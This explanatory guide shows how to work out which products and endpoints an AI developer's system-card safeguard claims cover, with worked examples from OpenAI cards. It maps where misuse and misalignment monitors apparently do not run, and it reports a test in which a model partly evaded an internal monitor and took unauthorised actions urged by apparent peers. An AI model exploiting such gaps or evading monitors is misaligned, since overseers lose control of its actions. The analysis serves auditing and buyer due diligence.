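# How to tell which products and endpoints a system card's safeguard claims cover

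## What system cards are, and the routes by which one model reaches its users

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model or product to report the safety tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing the model, which was then the most capable it had deployed broadly. Anthropic, Google and Meta publish similar documents under various names.

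Customers use a model together with the software around it, and that software changes from one route to the next, though people tend to talk about a system card as a description of "the model". Someone typing into ChatGPT, a programmer sending requests from her own code and a bank renting the model through Amazon's cloud may all be using GPT-6 Astra. A filter that OpenAI runs on ChatGPT doesn't cover the bank's use unless someone also runs it on the bank's route.

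A surface is a route by which a model reaches its users, such as a consumer app, a company workspace, a coding tool, a cloud service, or the developer's API (application programming interface), through which other software sends requests to the model. An endpoint is a single technical interface that accepts requests, and one API can have many.

### From model cards to system cards

Model cards preceded system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained machine-learning model attach a record of one to two pages. Companies were selling face recognition and similar software with systematic biases, and the errors were discovered only once the software was in use. The proposed card had nine headings, which covered details such as the model's version, its intended uses and its test results broken down by group. It also had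 an entry for out-of-scope uses, inspired by the warning labels on food and toys. The two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, which each do one job that a page or two can cover. The format caught on. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

Two pages are too few to document a chatbot that will discuss nearly anything with nearly anyone. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparative essay on a personal website, Samadi (2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-4 card with helping to establish the system card as a genre. In that card, OpenAI described changes to the model and to the product and system around it, so system cards have mixed the two almost from the start. The cards also grew longer, and Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages.

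In August 2025, when OpenAI released a pair of open-weight models called gpt-oss, it explained how it distinguishes a model card from a system card. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines.) OpenAI called the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) "a model card, rather than a system card" because other people would build the models into their own systems and make their own decisions about safety. It said some of them would need to add safeguards to match the protections on the models it serves itself. In this usage, a model card covers the weights, while a system card covers the weights as the developer serves them.

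Not everyone keeps to that usage. Google published a short "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, a model it serves itself, and put most of the safety argument in a separate Frontier Safety Framework report. Meta issued a single Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark, in which, as Samadi describes it, Meta concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable for deployment in one product, Meta AI.

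Google's second document and Meta's are both safety framework reports. A developer writes a risk policy that sets thresholds of dangerous capability in advance, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the report, it applies that policy to a particular model, assessing whether the model has reached a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI includes this assessment in the system card. Astra is its first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and the card's chapter on safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report. That report informed the company's Safety Advisory Group and then its leadership, who judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch.

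OpenAI assembled the evidence to decide whether to launch. It uses the evaluations in its cards as "one part" of its deployment decisions, according to a statement quoted by Tom's Guide in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Mitchell and colleagues had a wider readership in mind, including software developers designing a product, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's mistakes who might want a remedy. A hospital's purchasing manager wants to know what she gets on the plan she is about to buy, and she has to find the answer in a document that OpenAI wrote mainly to account for a launch. She may read only the card's seven opening points, which OpenAI also posted separately as a *Safety overview* (2026).

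### How GPT-6 Astra reached its users

On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised to offer the model on four paid ChatGPT plans (Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise) and through its own API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work, got the model first. It is hard to work out from these sources who got what.

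- ChatGPT now has several parts: Chat for conversation, Work for longer jobs, Codex for software development. Plus subscribers got Astra in Work and Codex but not in the ordinary chat window, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Having it there took a Pro plan.
- In Enterprise workspaces Astra was off by default. An administrator had to enable it, and OpenAI tells administrators on a help page that a member's access also depends on the roles they hold.
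- The API has 18 endpoints in the table on OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, and Astra works on three of them: Chat Completions, Responses and Batch.
- On Azure, Microsoft began with a Limited Access Program on 3 September. By 14 September it had retitled the same post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), to call the model generally available.
- Amazon's cloud division opened access on 8 September, in AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).
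- Other companies build Astra into their own products. GitHub (2026) added it to four plans of its coding assistant Copilot on 4 September, and Cognition was putting it into its coding agent Devin on launch day. People who use these tools may never deal with OpenAI at all.

These routes overlap. AWS lets customers set ChatGPT Work and Codex to use the copy of Astra on Bedrock, so an employee can use an OpenAI app while the model runs on Amazon's service. The same name can also refer to slightly different models. OpenAI mentions in a footnote to the launch page that the GPT-5.6 Sol (Astra's predecessor) in ChatGPT's Chat differs slightly from the one in the API, Codex and Work. The list of routes also keeps growing. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the card covering "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra.

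### Four kinds of safeguard, and how far each one reaches

In the Astra card, OpenAI describes four kinds of safeguard on what users can do with the model: trained behaviour, software that monitors and blocks, action against accounts, and special access for customers it has checked. Each safeguard depends on something different, which determines the products and endpoints it covers.

Model-level safeguards, meaning behaviour trained into the model, carry over between products most reliably. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse certain requests, and because that behaviour is stored in the weights, anyone who serves them gets it. On OpenAI's most severe biology prompts, Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses, against 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores measure the models' own answers without filters, so they should be informative about Astra on Azure or inside Copilot as well as in ChatGPT.

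Safeguards trained into a model are still not a guarantee, because instructions can shift trained behaviour. Developers who use the API can attach their own message to every prompt their customers send, and OpenAI warned in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that they might use this to get round the guardrails in the system message. To prevent this, OpenAI trained the model to put the system message above the developer's message, and the developer's above the user's. But this ranking is also trained behaviour, and OpenAI reported that one of its two main GPT-5 models had got worse at following it.

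Fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, can remove refusals altogether, which is the danger OpenAI described for gpt-oss. Customers cannot do this to Astra through OpenAI's own API, which does not offer fine-tuning for that model. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Two people can therefore send the same request to the same weights and get different answers, and a customer whose account nobody assesses presumably never gets the stricter boundary.

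A system-level safeguard is a separate piece of software. It works only if it sits in the serving path, the chain of machines between a user's request and the answer. Astra's misuse monitor, which looks for people seeking dangerous help, works in steps:

1. A fast classifier scans the conversation for anything touching on biological, chemical or cyber risk.
2. It passes what it flags to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner.
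3. The safety reasoner compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category.

For some higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's activations (the values it computes internally as it writes) and can hold back the text while a further check runs.

These safeguards are not part of the model's weights. A company that received only the weights would have no misuse monitor, and a firm building an app on somebody else's API could not recreate the activation classifier, because only whoever runs the model can see its activations. Coverage of any surface therefore depends on who operates the servers and what they have installed there. AWS advertises Bedrock's own inference engine (the software that runs the model) as part of its Astra offering, so a statement that OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra doesn't establish that Bedrock customers are covered.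 They may be, since OpenAI could have supplied the classifiers to Amazon. Coverage can also differ within one API. OpenAI does not run its misalignment monitor, which looks for the model acting outside what its user asked, on the Chat Completions endpoint.

Some system-level safeguards belong to particular apps. According to OpenAI's post for business customers, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, ChatGPT Work and Codex have confirmation policies, which can require a person's approval before consequential actions, and automated review of the model's tool use. How much such safeguards matter depends on the model. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of safety in computer use, where lower is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% without automated review and 4.3% with it, while Astra scored 2.4% and 1.8%. OpenAI chose the tasks because they provoke bad behaviour, so the scores are a poor guide to everyday use.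 But the gap for Sol is large, and anyone who read only the 4.3% and then called Sol through the API without a reviewer of their own would have overestimated its safety.

A claim about protections for teenagers can cover both behavior trained into the model and features of a product. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter boundaries for users under 18, but break reminders and parental controls are features of ChatGPT, so a homework app built on the API would not inherit them. Even the trained boundaries take effect only when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, so somebody has to supply that information on the homework app.

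Account-level enforcement needs an identity to act against and some record of what that identity did. When an account's activity passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may escalate it to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human one. It can then add monitoring, impose stricter blocking, restrict access to the riskiest capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI states that thresholds and practices "vary by product surface", which makes sense because a ChatGPT account usually belongs to the person typing, while an API account belongs to a business that may have a million customers, all of whom would be affected by a ban. OpenAI therefore lets API customers attach an optional safety identifier to their traffic, so that it can act against one end user.

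Eligible API customers can get Zero Data Retention, contract terms under which OpenAI does not store their requests and answers, so there is less to review later. OpenAI's threat model also includes users who split a harmful project into harmless-looking steps across accounts and products. This is even harder to detect when some of the accounts are with GitHub or Amazon.

Vetted access loosens restrictions for customers whom OpenAI has checked. OpenAI runs one such programme for cybersecurity (Trusted Access for Cyber, which it also calls Daybreak access) and another for biology research. The version of Astra that launched in September refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a security flaw, and OpenAI said it would relax this for Daybreak customers in the following weeks. A claim that Astra refuses such work is therefore about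 general access. An individual in the Daybreak programme who has not turned on Advanced Account Security still gets the standard version. Microsoft's Limited Access Program was separate, and approval by one company does not necessarily count at the other.

Suppose a buyer at an insurance company is about to rent a model through a cloud platform, and she reads in the developer's system card that "our classifiers block this content". The classifiers exist, and the tests of them may be sound. But her requests will go to the cloud company's endpoint, and her staff have no accounts with the developer. Because "our" doesn't specify whose servers the classifiers run on, she can't tell from that sentence whether the claim covers her.

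## Finding which card, addendum or update applies to a product

The insurance buyer needs the current version of the right document before she can judge what "our classifiers" covers. OpenAI edits its cards after launch, adds new models to the cards of existing ones, and sometimes describes a model's safeguards only by referring to another model's card. She therefore can't rely on a product's name or the date at the top of a card to tell her which document applies or whether it is current.

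### Cards that change after launch

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users of ChatGPT and Codex on 23 April 2026, but did not yet offer it in the API. "API deployments require different safeguards," OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), adding that it was still working out the requirements with partners and customers. On 24 April, it added a note at the top of the post saying that GPT-5.5 was now available in the API and that the company had updated the system card to describe the additional safeguards.

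On launch day, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contained little about the API. It said that OpenAI puts a confirmation policy in the system message in both ChatGPT and the API, and that API developers can customise the policy. It also said that OpenAI's ban on malicious cyber activity applies on every product surface, but that enforcement thresholds vary by surface. It described OpenAI's cyber classifiers without naming any surface.

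The next day OpenAI added three paragraphs to the passage on enforcement against accounts:

- API customers who serve many end users can attach the same safety identifier that OpenAI later described for Astra.
- With customers who handle a lot of cybersecurity work, or who serve coding and similar uses, OpenAI makes special arrangements. It either preserves content that its classifiers flag as a severe cyber risk, so that its staff can investigate, or exchanges threat intelligence with the customer.
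- For the majority of customers, who do little cyber work, OpenAI is "continuing our existing safety posture".

The new measures are a thin addition for a company that had held back the API because it needed different safeguards. The identifier helps only if the customer sends it, the special arrangements cover only the customers OpenAI makes them with, and neither measure filters requests or answers. The safeguards section's text on biological risk is the same in both versions. OpenAI may well do more than it publishes, since an internal version of the cyber chapter went to its Safety Advisory Group, but a buyer can check only what is in the card.

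The update implies that OpenAI runs its classifiers on at least some API traffic, since it couldn't otherwise preserve API content that they have flagged. A coverage table is useful for recording such findings, with one row for each safeguard claim, one column for each surface, and each cell marked as stated, excluded, conditional or not stated. For GPT-5.5's cyber classifiers, the API cell would have been marked "not stated" on 23 April and could have been changed to "conditional" a day later.

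Both versions of the GPT-5.5 system card have the same title and the same date, 23 April 2026, so a citation that gives only those could refer to either. OpenAI put the notice of the update in the last paragraph of the amended web page's introduction. A PDF of the launch version has no notice, so someone who saved it in April can't tell from the file that OpenAI has since changed the text.

OpenAI keeps a change log at the top of Astra's system card, with six entries for September. On 9 September it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, with a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's launch-day scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier run.

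Updates may appear in the body of a system card as well as in a change log. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July, but a passage in the middle on prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) begins "Added August 3, 2026".

### Safeguards described in another model's card

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models in the same family as Astra. OpenAI released them on 22 September and described them in an appendix to the Astra card, after about ten chapters on Astra. To find their safeguards, a reader needs the GPT-5.6 card, because OpenAI writes in the appendix that it has implemented "the same set of safeguards" for Sol and Luna that it detailed there for their predecessors. The safeguards differ from Astra's because, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, while Sol and Luna are only at High, as GPT-5.6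 was.

So the reader has to go from the Astra card to the July one, where OpenAI says that a passage on safeguards applies to all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) unless it names a model. The passage on activation classifiers names Sol and Terra, the models OpenAI added them for. GPT-6 Luna inherits from GPT-5.6 Luna, so it presumably has no activation classifiers.

Even for Sol, "the same set" can't mean the same software. In its chapter on Astra's safeguards, OpenAI explains that activation patterns differ across models, so it trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one. GPT-6 Sol must therefore have its own classifier. The appendix scores how often Sol and Luna answer safely without filters, but it has no results for the classifiers that look for misuse. The older results cover earlier systems. In July, for instance, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6's safeguards had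 caught 93.5% of key prompts from testers attempting a set of new biology tasks, a figure it called early. Sol and Luna inherit the design of the safeguards and OpenAI's judgement that this design is good enough for models at their level.

It is less clear whether Sol and Luna also inherit Astra's misalignment monitor. OpenAI called the external version of that monitor "new" in September, so it probably isn't among the safeguards described in July. OpenAI also doesn't list it among the safeguards in the opening summary of the GPT-5.6 card, or state anywhere in the Sol and Luna appendix that it covers customers' use of these models.

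In the appendix, OpenAI reports testing whether GPT-6 Sol could commit sabotage without setting off "our production monitoring system", which pages the security team about the most serious cases. Despite the word "production", this system seems to monitor OpenAI's internal use rather than customer traffic. OpenAI also describes its monitoring of internal Astra use as paging staff who can stop the work, and the passage doesn't mention any customer product or endpoint. The test shows that the monitor exists and that Sol has some success at evading its top alert, but not that anyone runs the monitor on customers' Sol agents.

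The entry for GPT-6 Sol should therefore be "not stated" rather than "excluded", because OpenAI could have switched the monitor on without writing about it. A firm that moves its agents from Astra to Sol to save money would be moving from a model with a stated monitor to one without, and Sol behaved worse in one of OpenAI's tests. In that test, models came across a message board where apparent peers tried to draw them into unauthorised actions. Among the runs in which the model found the board, Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 11% and Astra in none. However, Sol is much weaker at hacking, which limits the damage it could do.

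Beyond the July card, OpenAI relies largely on two older cards for its account of how attackers might use the models, the GPT-5.3 Codex card for cybersecurity and the GPT-5 card for biology. Someone who wants to know both what the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol are and what they are for has to read four cards.

### Appendices and addenda

A week after Sol and Luna, OpenAI added dots, its always-on agents, to the same page. People can reach them through ChatGPT, text messages, email and Slack. Here the main text does apply. OpenAI writes that the safeguards for dots "build on" the protections it described for Astra, and the appendix covers what it changed for agents that work for long periods without being asked:

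- It wrote a custom confirmation policy and gave it higher priority than Codex gives its own.
- It extended the misalignment monitor to the dots harness, the software that runs the model and its tools.
- It gave extra instructions to Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands before they run.

For the dots appendix, a reader has to go back to the Astra chapters earlier on the same page, while for the Sol and Luna appendix she has to go to a different page. Each appendix also records its own launch decision, with its own internal safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group. A reader can tell which safeguards apply only from the sentence in which OpenAI makes the reference, not from the text's position inside the Astra card.

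That sentence can be imprecise. OpenAI also writes that dots have the same system-level safeguards as Astra "in other product surfaces", without listing the surfaces. This can't be true of every safeguard on every surface, because OpenAI leaves the Chat Completions endpoint out of its misalignment monitoring. The claim is probably about misuse only, since it appears under a heading about the misuse monitor and OpenAI follows it with a comparison of blocking rates in dots and in Codex.

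OpenAI also publishes addenda, which are separate documents whose titles link them to an earlier card. Its index of cards, *Deployment safety*, includes an "Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card: GPT-6.1 Terra", which a customer looking for a GPT-6.1 or Terra card could easily miss. The title alone doesn't establish that Terra has Astra's safeguards. Even Sol and Luna, which the Astra card itself covers, don't have all of those safeguards, so a reader of the Terra addendum should first find the sentence that names the source of Terra's safeguards.

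By the end of October, four documents applied to Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-6 family. OpenAI's index had an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and a further addendum for Luna dated 29 October. These added to the September appendix and the GPT-5.6 card behind it.

### Cards and models with confusing names

OpenAI names some cards after a product. In its index, it describes the ChatGPT Images 2.6 card as covering "model capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards, and image provenance" (how people can tell where an image came from), but doesn't mention developers. The index entry for GPT-Live-1.1 has no description. If a developer can call the model behind such a product through the API, she needs to know whether the checks on the product also run on her requests. A title with "ChatGPT" in it is no evidence that they do, and OpenAI's remark about GPT-5.5 that API deployments require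 different safeguards is a good reason not to assume it.

The reader needs a sentence that names the surface a safeguard applies to. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI writes that it provides the confirmation policy "in ChatGPT and API deployment", so that safeguard covers both. It also writes that "on ChatGPT" it applies extra content protections for users it believes may be under 18, which leaves it unclear whether the API has them too. If a card's sentences about a safeguard name only ChatGPT, or no surface at all, the API column should read "not stated".

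Model names can also mislead, since one name may cover two models. In August, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. OpenAI published a separate card for the new versions, which distinguishes them from the old ones by month of release. The August versions have the safeguards described in the July GPT-5.6 card, but their safety scores are new, so an employee who uses Sol in both Chat and Codex needs a different document for each. An even earlier card covers the preview of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI first gave to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and it shares some sentences with the July card.

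Near-identical names can also belong to different models. GPT-5.5 Instant is a separate model from GPT-5.5 and has its own card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which refers to GPT-5.5 as "GPT-5.5 Thinking" to avoid confusion. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with more computation running in parallel. OpenAI generally treats the GPT-5.5 safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the setting could change the risk. The GPT-5.5 card therefore applies to Pro, except where Pro has its own result.

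### A short procedure

1. Write down the exact name of the model, the product or endpoint, and the version or month if the developer gives one. Search the developer's index for that name, and then for addenda and updates to the rest of the family.
2. Read the change log. Then search the text itself for "added", "updated" and the names of recent months, because a developer may date an amendment only in the paragraph it affects.
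3. Follow each reference until it reaches a passage that describes the safeguard itself. Phrases such as "the same set of safeguards" or "as described in" mean that there is another document to open. At each stop, check which models the passage names, as with the activation classifiers that GPT-5.6 Luna never had.
4. Note two dates for every document, that of its latest amendment and that of the day you read it. The publication date is not enough, as the GPT-5.5 card shows.
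5. Save a copy of every document in the chain. A reference leads to a web page that the developer can edit, so if OpenAI amends the GPT-5.6 card next month, the description of GPT-6 Sol's safeguards will change too, and there may be no new entry in the Astra card's log.

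## Reading a safeguard claim word by word: the GPT-5 card as a worked example

After finding the right document, a reader still has to work out what each sentence in it covers. OpenAI's GPT-5 card of August 2025 is good to practise on because it names the models one by one and covers the API in a separate passage, which makes it fairly easy to see where each claim stops. The card is now a historical example, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times, but the company still uses two of the safeguards the card describes, the two-step misuse monitor and the safety identifier.

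### What to write down for each claim

Copy the claim out word for word, and note five things about it before filling in any cells of the coverage table:

- the kind of safeguard (trained behaviour, software around the model, action against accounts, or vetted access) and the sort of harm it is for
- the models the developer names
- the surfaces the developer names, if any
- the users, since in an API the word can mean either developers or the developers' own customers
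- the strength of the wording, from "runs for all" down to "may" and "can"

The next step is to go through the surfaces one at a time. A cell is *stated* if the developer has written that the safeguard applies there, and *excluded* if the developer has written that it doesn't. It is *conditional* if coverage depends on something else, such as a contract, the customer's own code or the developer's discretion. Otherwise it is *not stated*. A surface that offers several models with different safeguards needs more than one column.

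"Excluded" will probably be the rarest mark, because a developer has little reason to point out a gap in its safeguards. OpenAI does state an exclusion in the small coverage table on its developer page *Misalignment monitoring*. The entry for Chat Completions requests reads "Not covered by this monitoring system", and a note adds that other safety checks still apply. So an exclusion in one row of a table doesn't mean the next row is excluded too.

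The mark "not stated" leaves open whether a safeguard applies, but people will misuse it, reading it as a yes when the developer seems careful and as a no when it doesn't. The safeguard may be missing, and the developer would then have no false statement to correct, because it never claimed otherwise. The safeguard may also exist, because a card is an incomplete record of what a developer does. As with Astra, OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on GPT-5's biological safeguards, leaving out details that might help attackers, and it refers readers to an earlier card for the threat model.

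The GPT-5 card's introduction also leaves out a model that developers could use through the API. It lists the models to which OpenAI gives developers direct API access, and all of them are "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025), published the same day as the card, says that ChatGPT's fast, non-reasoning model was available in the API too, as gpt-5-chat-latest. A model's absence from the card's list therefore didn't mean that developers couldn't use it.

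A buyer who finds a "not stated" cell should ask the supplier about it. If she can't get an answer, she should plan as though the safeguard is missing, since an unnecessary second filter is usually a smaller problem than having no filter. But she shouldn't write in her own report that it is missing, because she doesn't know that.

### What the "100%" is a percentage of

The GPT-5 card uses six model names. Two are fast models (gpt-5-main and gpt-5-main-mini) and three are thinking models (gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano). The sixth, gpt-5-thinking-pro, refers to gpt-5-thinking with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. At launch this setting was available only in ChatGPT, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. ChatGPT users didn't necessarily pick a model themselves, because software called a router chose between the fast and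 thinking models. The mini versions took over once a user reached the usage limit.

The easiest claim to record is the one about safe-completions, a training method in which OpenAI rewards the model for giving a safe answer. Older methods taught the model to comply or refuse depending on the request. With safe-completions, it can answer a risky biology question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. OpenAI writes that "all of the GPT-5 models" have this training. "All" refers to models here, and trained behaviour is part of a model's weights wherever the model is served, so every column gets "stated".

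In the chapter on safeguards, OpenAI says more narrowly that it trained gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, and never to give detailed, usable help on dual-use topics, meaning research that could serve either medicine or a weapon. "All" and "never" describe what OpenAI trained the models to do. On hard prompts from biologists who were trying to get round the training, gpt-5-thinking gave a safe response about 92% of the time. The row in the table should therefore read "trained to refuse", not "refuses".

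The claim people are most likely to repeat is about the misuse monitor. OpenAI writes that its system-level protections "cover 100%" of production traffic for gpt-5-thinking, including the pro setting, and for gpt-5-thinking-mini. That claim applies to only three of the card's six models. The card's opening sentence describes GPT-5 as a system in which the fast model "answers most questions", so most of the questions people asked GPT-5 in ChatGPT went to a model for which OpenAI makes no claim about this monitor. Leaving out the model names would turn the claim into "OpenAI monitors 100% of GPT-5 traffic", which is a badly wrong summary.

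This also means that a ChatGPT user could not easily tell whether the claim covered her. The router chose a model based partly on how complex her question was and whether she had written "think hard about this". One question might go to a model with a stated monitor and the next to a model without one, in the same app and on the same plan. A single column for ChatGPT would hide this difference, so the table needs two.

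"Cover" is one of two other words in the claim that need care. This monitor works in two steps, like Astra's, but its fast classifier passes only conversations about biology to the slower reasoning model. So, as OpenAI describes it, the monitor doesn't check for fraud, malware or hate speech, even on the traffic it covers completely. It can also miss dangerous content in the conversations it covers. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous biology.

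The other is "production", which presumably means live customer requests, not OpenAI's internal tests. But OpenAI doesn't say whose production it means, and it launched GPT-5 in several Microsoft products on the same day, including GitHub Copilot and the Azure cloud. If OpenAI counted only requests to its own servers, 100% would still be accurate with all of Microsoft's traffic left out. The cell for Microsoft's products should read "not stated".

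OpenAI builds its broadest safety claim on these narrower ones, writing that "in the presence of these safeguards", users cannot cause severe harm in the ways its threat model describes. Because of that phrase, the claim doesn't cover customers whose model or surface lacks the monitor. Later in the chapter OpenAI concedes that someone may still discover a universal jailbreak (a single trick that gets round the protections across many requests), so even for the named models "cannot" is stronger than the rest of the argument supports.

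### Why nano is missing

OpenAI lists three thinking models as available through the API, and writes that the monitor "runs for all" traffic to two of them. The claim omits gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest and cheapest of the three. When a claim omits a model like this, it helps to search the rest of the document for the model's name and a reason for the omission.

The GPT-5 card mentions nano in the introduction, in the description of how OpenAI trains reasoning models, in some tests of factual accuracy and in an appendix of standard safety tests. The text of the chapter on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers the biology tests and the safeguards, doesn't mention it. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because the chapter names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini together, without nano, when it describes the training on biological threats, the monitor, the scanning of conversations,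 the new API field, identity checks for developers and the planned special access for life scientists.

There is an innocent explanation. Perhaps only models that OpenAI treats as High capability in biology need the monitor, and nano isn't good enough at biology to qualify. Quite a lot of evidence supports this:

- OpenAI presents the safeguards as a consequence of the High label. In the introduction it decides to treat gpt-5-thinking as High and, in the same sentence, to activate "the associated safeguards". It reasoned the same way in an earlier card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, for the first release it treated as High in biology.
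- Nano is clearly weaker at science. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, it scored 71.2%, against 82.3% for the mini model and 85.7% for the full one, as OpenAI reported in its post for developers.
- Nano also scored below o4-mini, which got 81.4% on the same test. OpenAI had released o4-mini in April 2025, before it treated anything as High in biology. If o4-mini didn't need these safeguards, it would be odd for nano to need them.

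GPQA isn't a test of weapons knowledge, so the scores are only a rough guide, but they all point the same way.

The rule doesn't quite fit the card, because OpenAI monitors gpt-5-thinking-mini but never names that model as High. Either OpenAI applied the label to mini without writing it down, or it had some other reason to extend the monitor. One possible reason, though this is a guess, is that ChatGPT switched people to mini once they reached their limits, so if mini had been unmonitored, anyone could have escaped the monitor by using up their allowance.

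In another passage, OpenAI writes that it decided to treat "this launch" as High. Nano was part of the launch, so read literally, this would make nano High too, and it ought to have the monitor. OpenAI probably didn't mean it that literally, since it goes on to refer to "this model" in the singular. Still, "this launch" is too broad to explain why OpenAI doesn't monitor nano, and another phrase in the card is too narrow to explain why it does monitor mini.

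It also isn't safe to assume that a smaller model is less dangerous. In the card's cybersecurity tests, gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than gpt-5-thinking at simulated attacks on a network, and with hints it was the first model to solve one of the scenarios. OpenAI still concluded that "the gpt-5 model series" was below its High threshold for cybersecurity. A similar statement that nano was below the threshold for biology would have settled the question, but OpenAI didn't make one.

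OpenAI most likely didn't run the biology monitor on nano, and most likely had a decent reason. But this is inferred from scores and naming patterns, while the table records what OpenAI claimed. So the cell reads "not stated", and the explanation goes in a note beside it. Anyone who later gets an answer from OpenAI can change the cell and see whether the note was right.

The same applies to gpt-5-chat-latest, the fast model in the API. The names are easy to confuse because the API model called simply "gpt-5" is the thinking model. The monitor claim covers that model even when a developer sets its reasoning to "minimal" for quicker answers. A developer who switches to gpt-5-chat-latest, perhaps to make an app feel like ChatGPT, pays the same price for a model without a stated monitor.

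### How the promise changes in the API

So far the API column looks easy to fill in for the two models OpenAI names, because OpenAI sells both through the API and writes that the monitor runs for all their traffic. But the card's "API access" passage uses different verbs.

In the general description, the reasoning model decides whether an answer "can safely be shown to the user". That sounds as if an answer must pass the check before anyone reads it. In the API passage, OpenAI writes that it "may not show" flagged users an answer until the monitor has confirmed that the answer is harmless. Here "may not" means that OpenAI might hold the answer back, not that it promises to. In other cases it "may run" the monitor while the model is still writing, and interrupt the answer.

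Both descriptions can be true, because a monitor can run on every request without finishing before the user sees the answer. Many apps stream answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. If the check finishes after the user has read the answer, OpenAI can still investigate the account and ban the user, but it can't withhold the answer. These two claims need separate rows. The claim that the monitor runs on API traffic is stated, while the claim that it holds back an answer until the check finishes is conditional, and OpenAI decides when that happens.

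OpenAI's current developer documentation fits this reading. Its *Safety checks* page describes delayed streaming as an early step OpenAI may take against a user who seems to be violating its policies. OpenAI runs extra checks before showing the answer, and the user sees no text if the answer fails them. If OpenAI uses this delay against particular users, everyone else's text presumably starts to appear without it. The page is much newer than the card, so it is only indirect evidence of what happened in August 2025.

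When a general sentence and a specific one differ like this, the specific one is the better guide. This also applies to bans. Early in the safeguards chapter, OpenAI describes an active pipeline "to ban users" who ask for dangerous biology. Near the end, it says users who try this "may get banned". So the pipeline exists, but a ban isn't certain in any particular case.

### The safety identifier

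The card uses weaker verbs for the API because OpenAI often can't see who is asking. OpenAI admits that it can be hard to tell whether a developer is trying to extract dangerous information or a customer is doing so without the developer's knowledge. GPT-5 was the first model OpenAI released in the API while treating it as High in biology, and for that release it introduced a new field, safety_identifier.

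The field is a short string of characters that a developer's software sends with a request, to show which of her end users the request came from. According to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*, it replaces an older field called "user". OpenAI advises developers to hash the username or email address, which means scrambling it in a consistent way, so that OpenAI can recognise the same person again without learning who she is. Protection against an individual abuser then depends on a chain of events:

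1. The developer sends the identifier. She doesn't have to.
2. OpenAI detects malicious use by the person behind that identifier, which starts an automated and human review.
3. OpenAI may hold back answers to that person while it checks them, and may ban him by rejecting all his future requests.

If the developer doesn't send identifiers and OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it "will recommend" that she start, and "may revoke" her access if she decides not to. OpenAI therefore commits only to making a recommendation, and only to developers whose traffic has already included such requests.

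More than a year later, OpenAI's developer page still describes identifiers as "recommended but not required". But developers have their own reason to use them. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to GPT-5. With identifiers, it can block only the person responsible, which, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, reduces the chance that one abuser disrupts everyone else's access. OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier.

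Developers also have to send the identifier separately through each API and in each session, because it doesn't carry over. In June 2026 OpenAI listed the Responses and Chat Completions APIs as accepting the field, with an equivalent for Realtime, its interface for live sessions. It has since added the Images API. A developer who sends the identifier with text requests but forgets it with image requests has end-user protection only for text, and might not notice.

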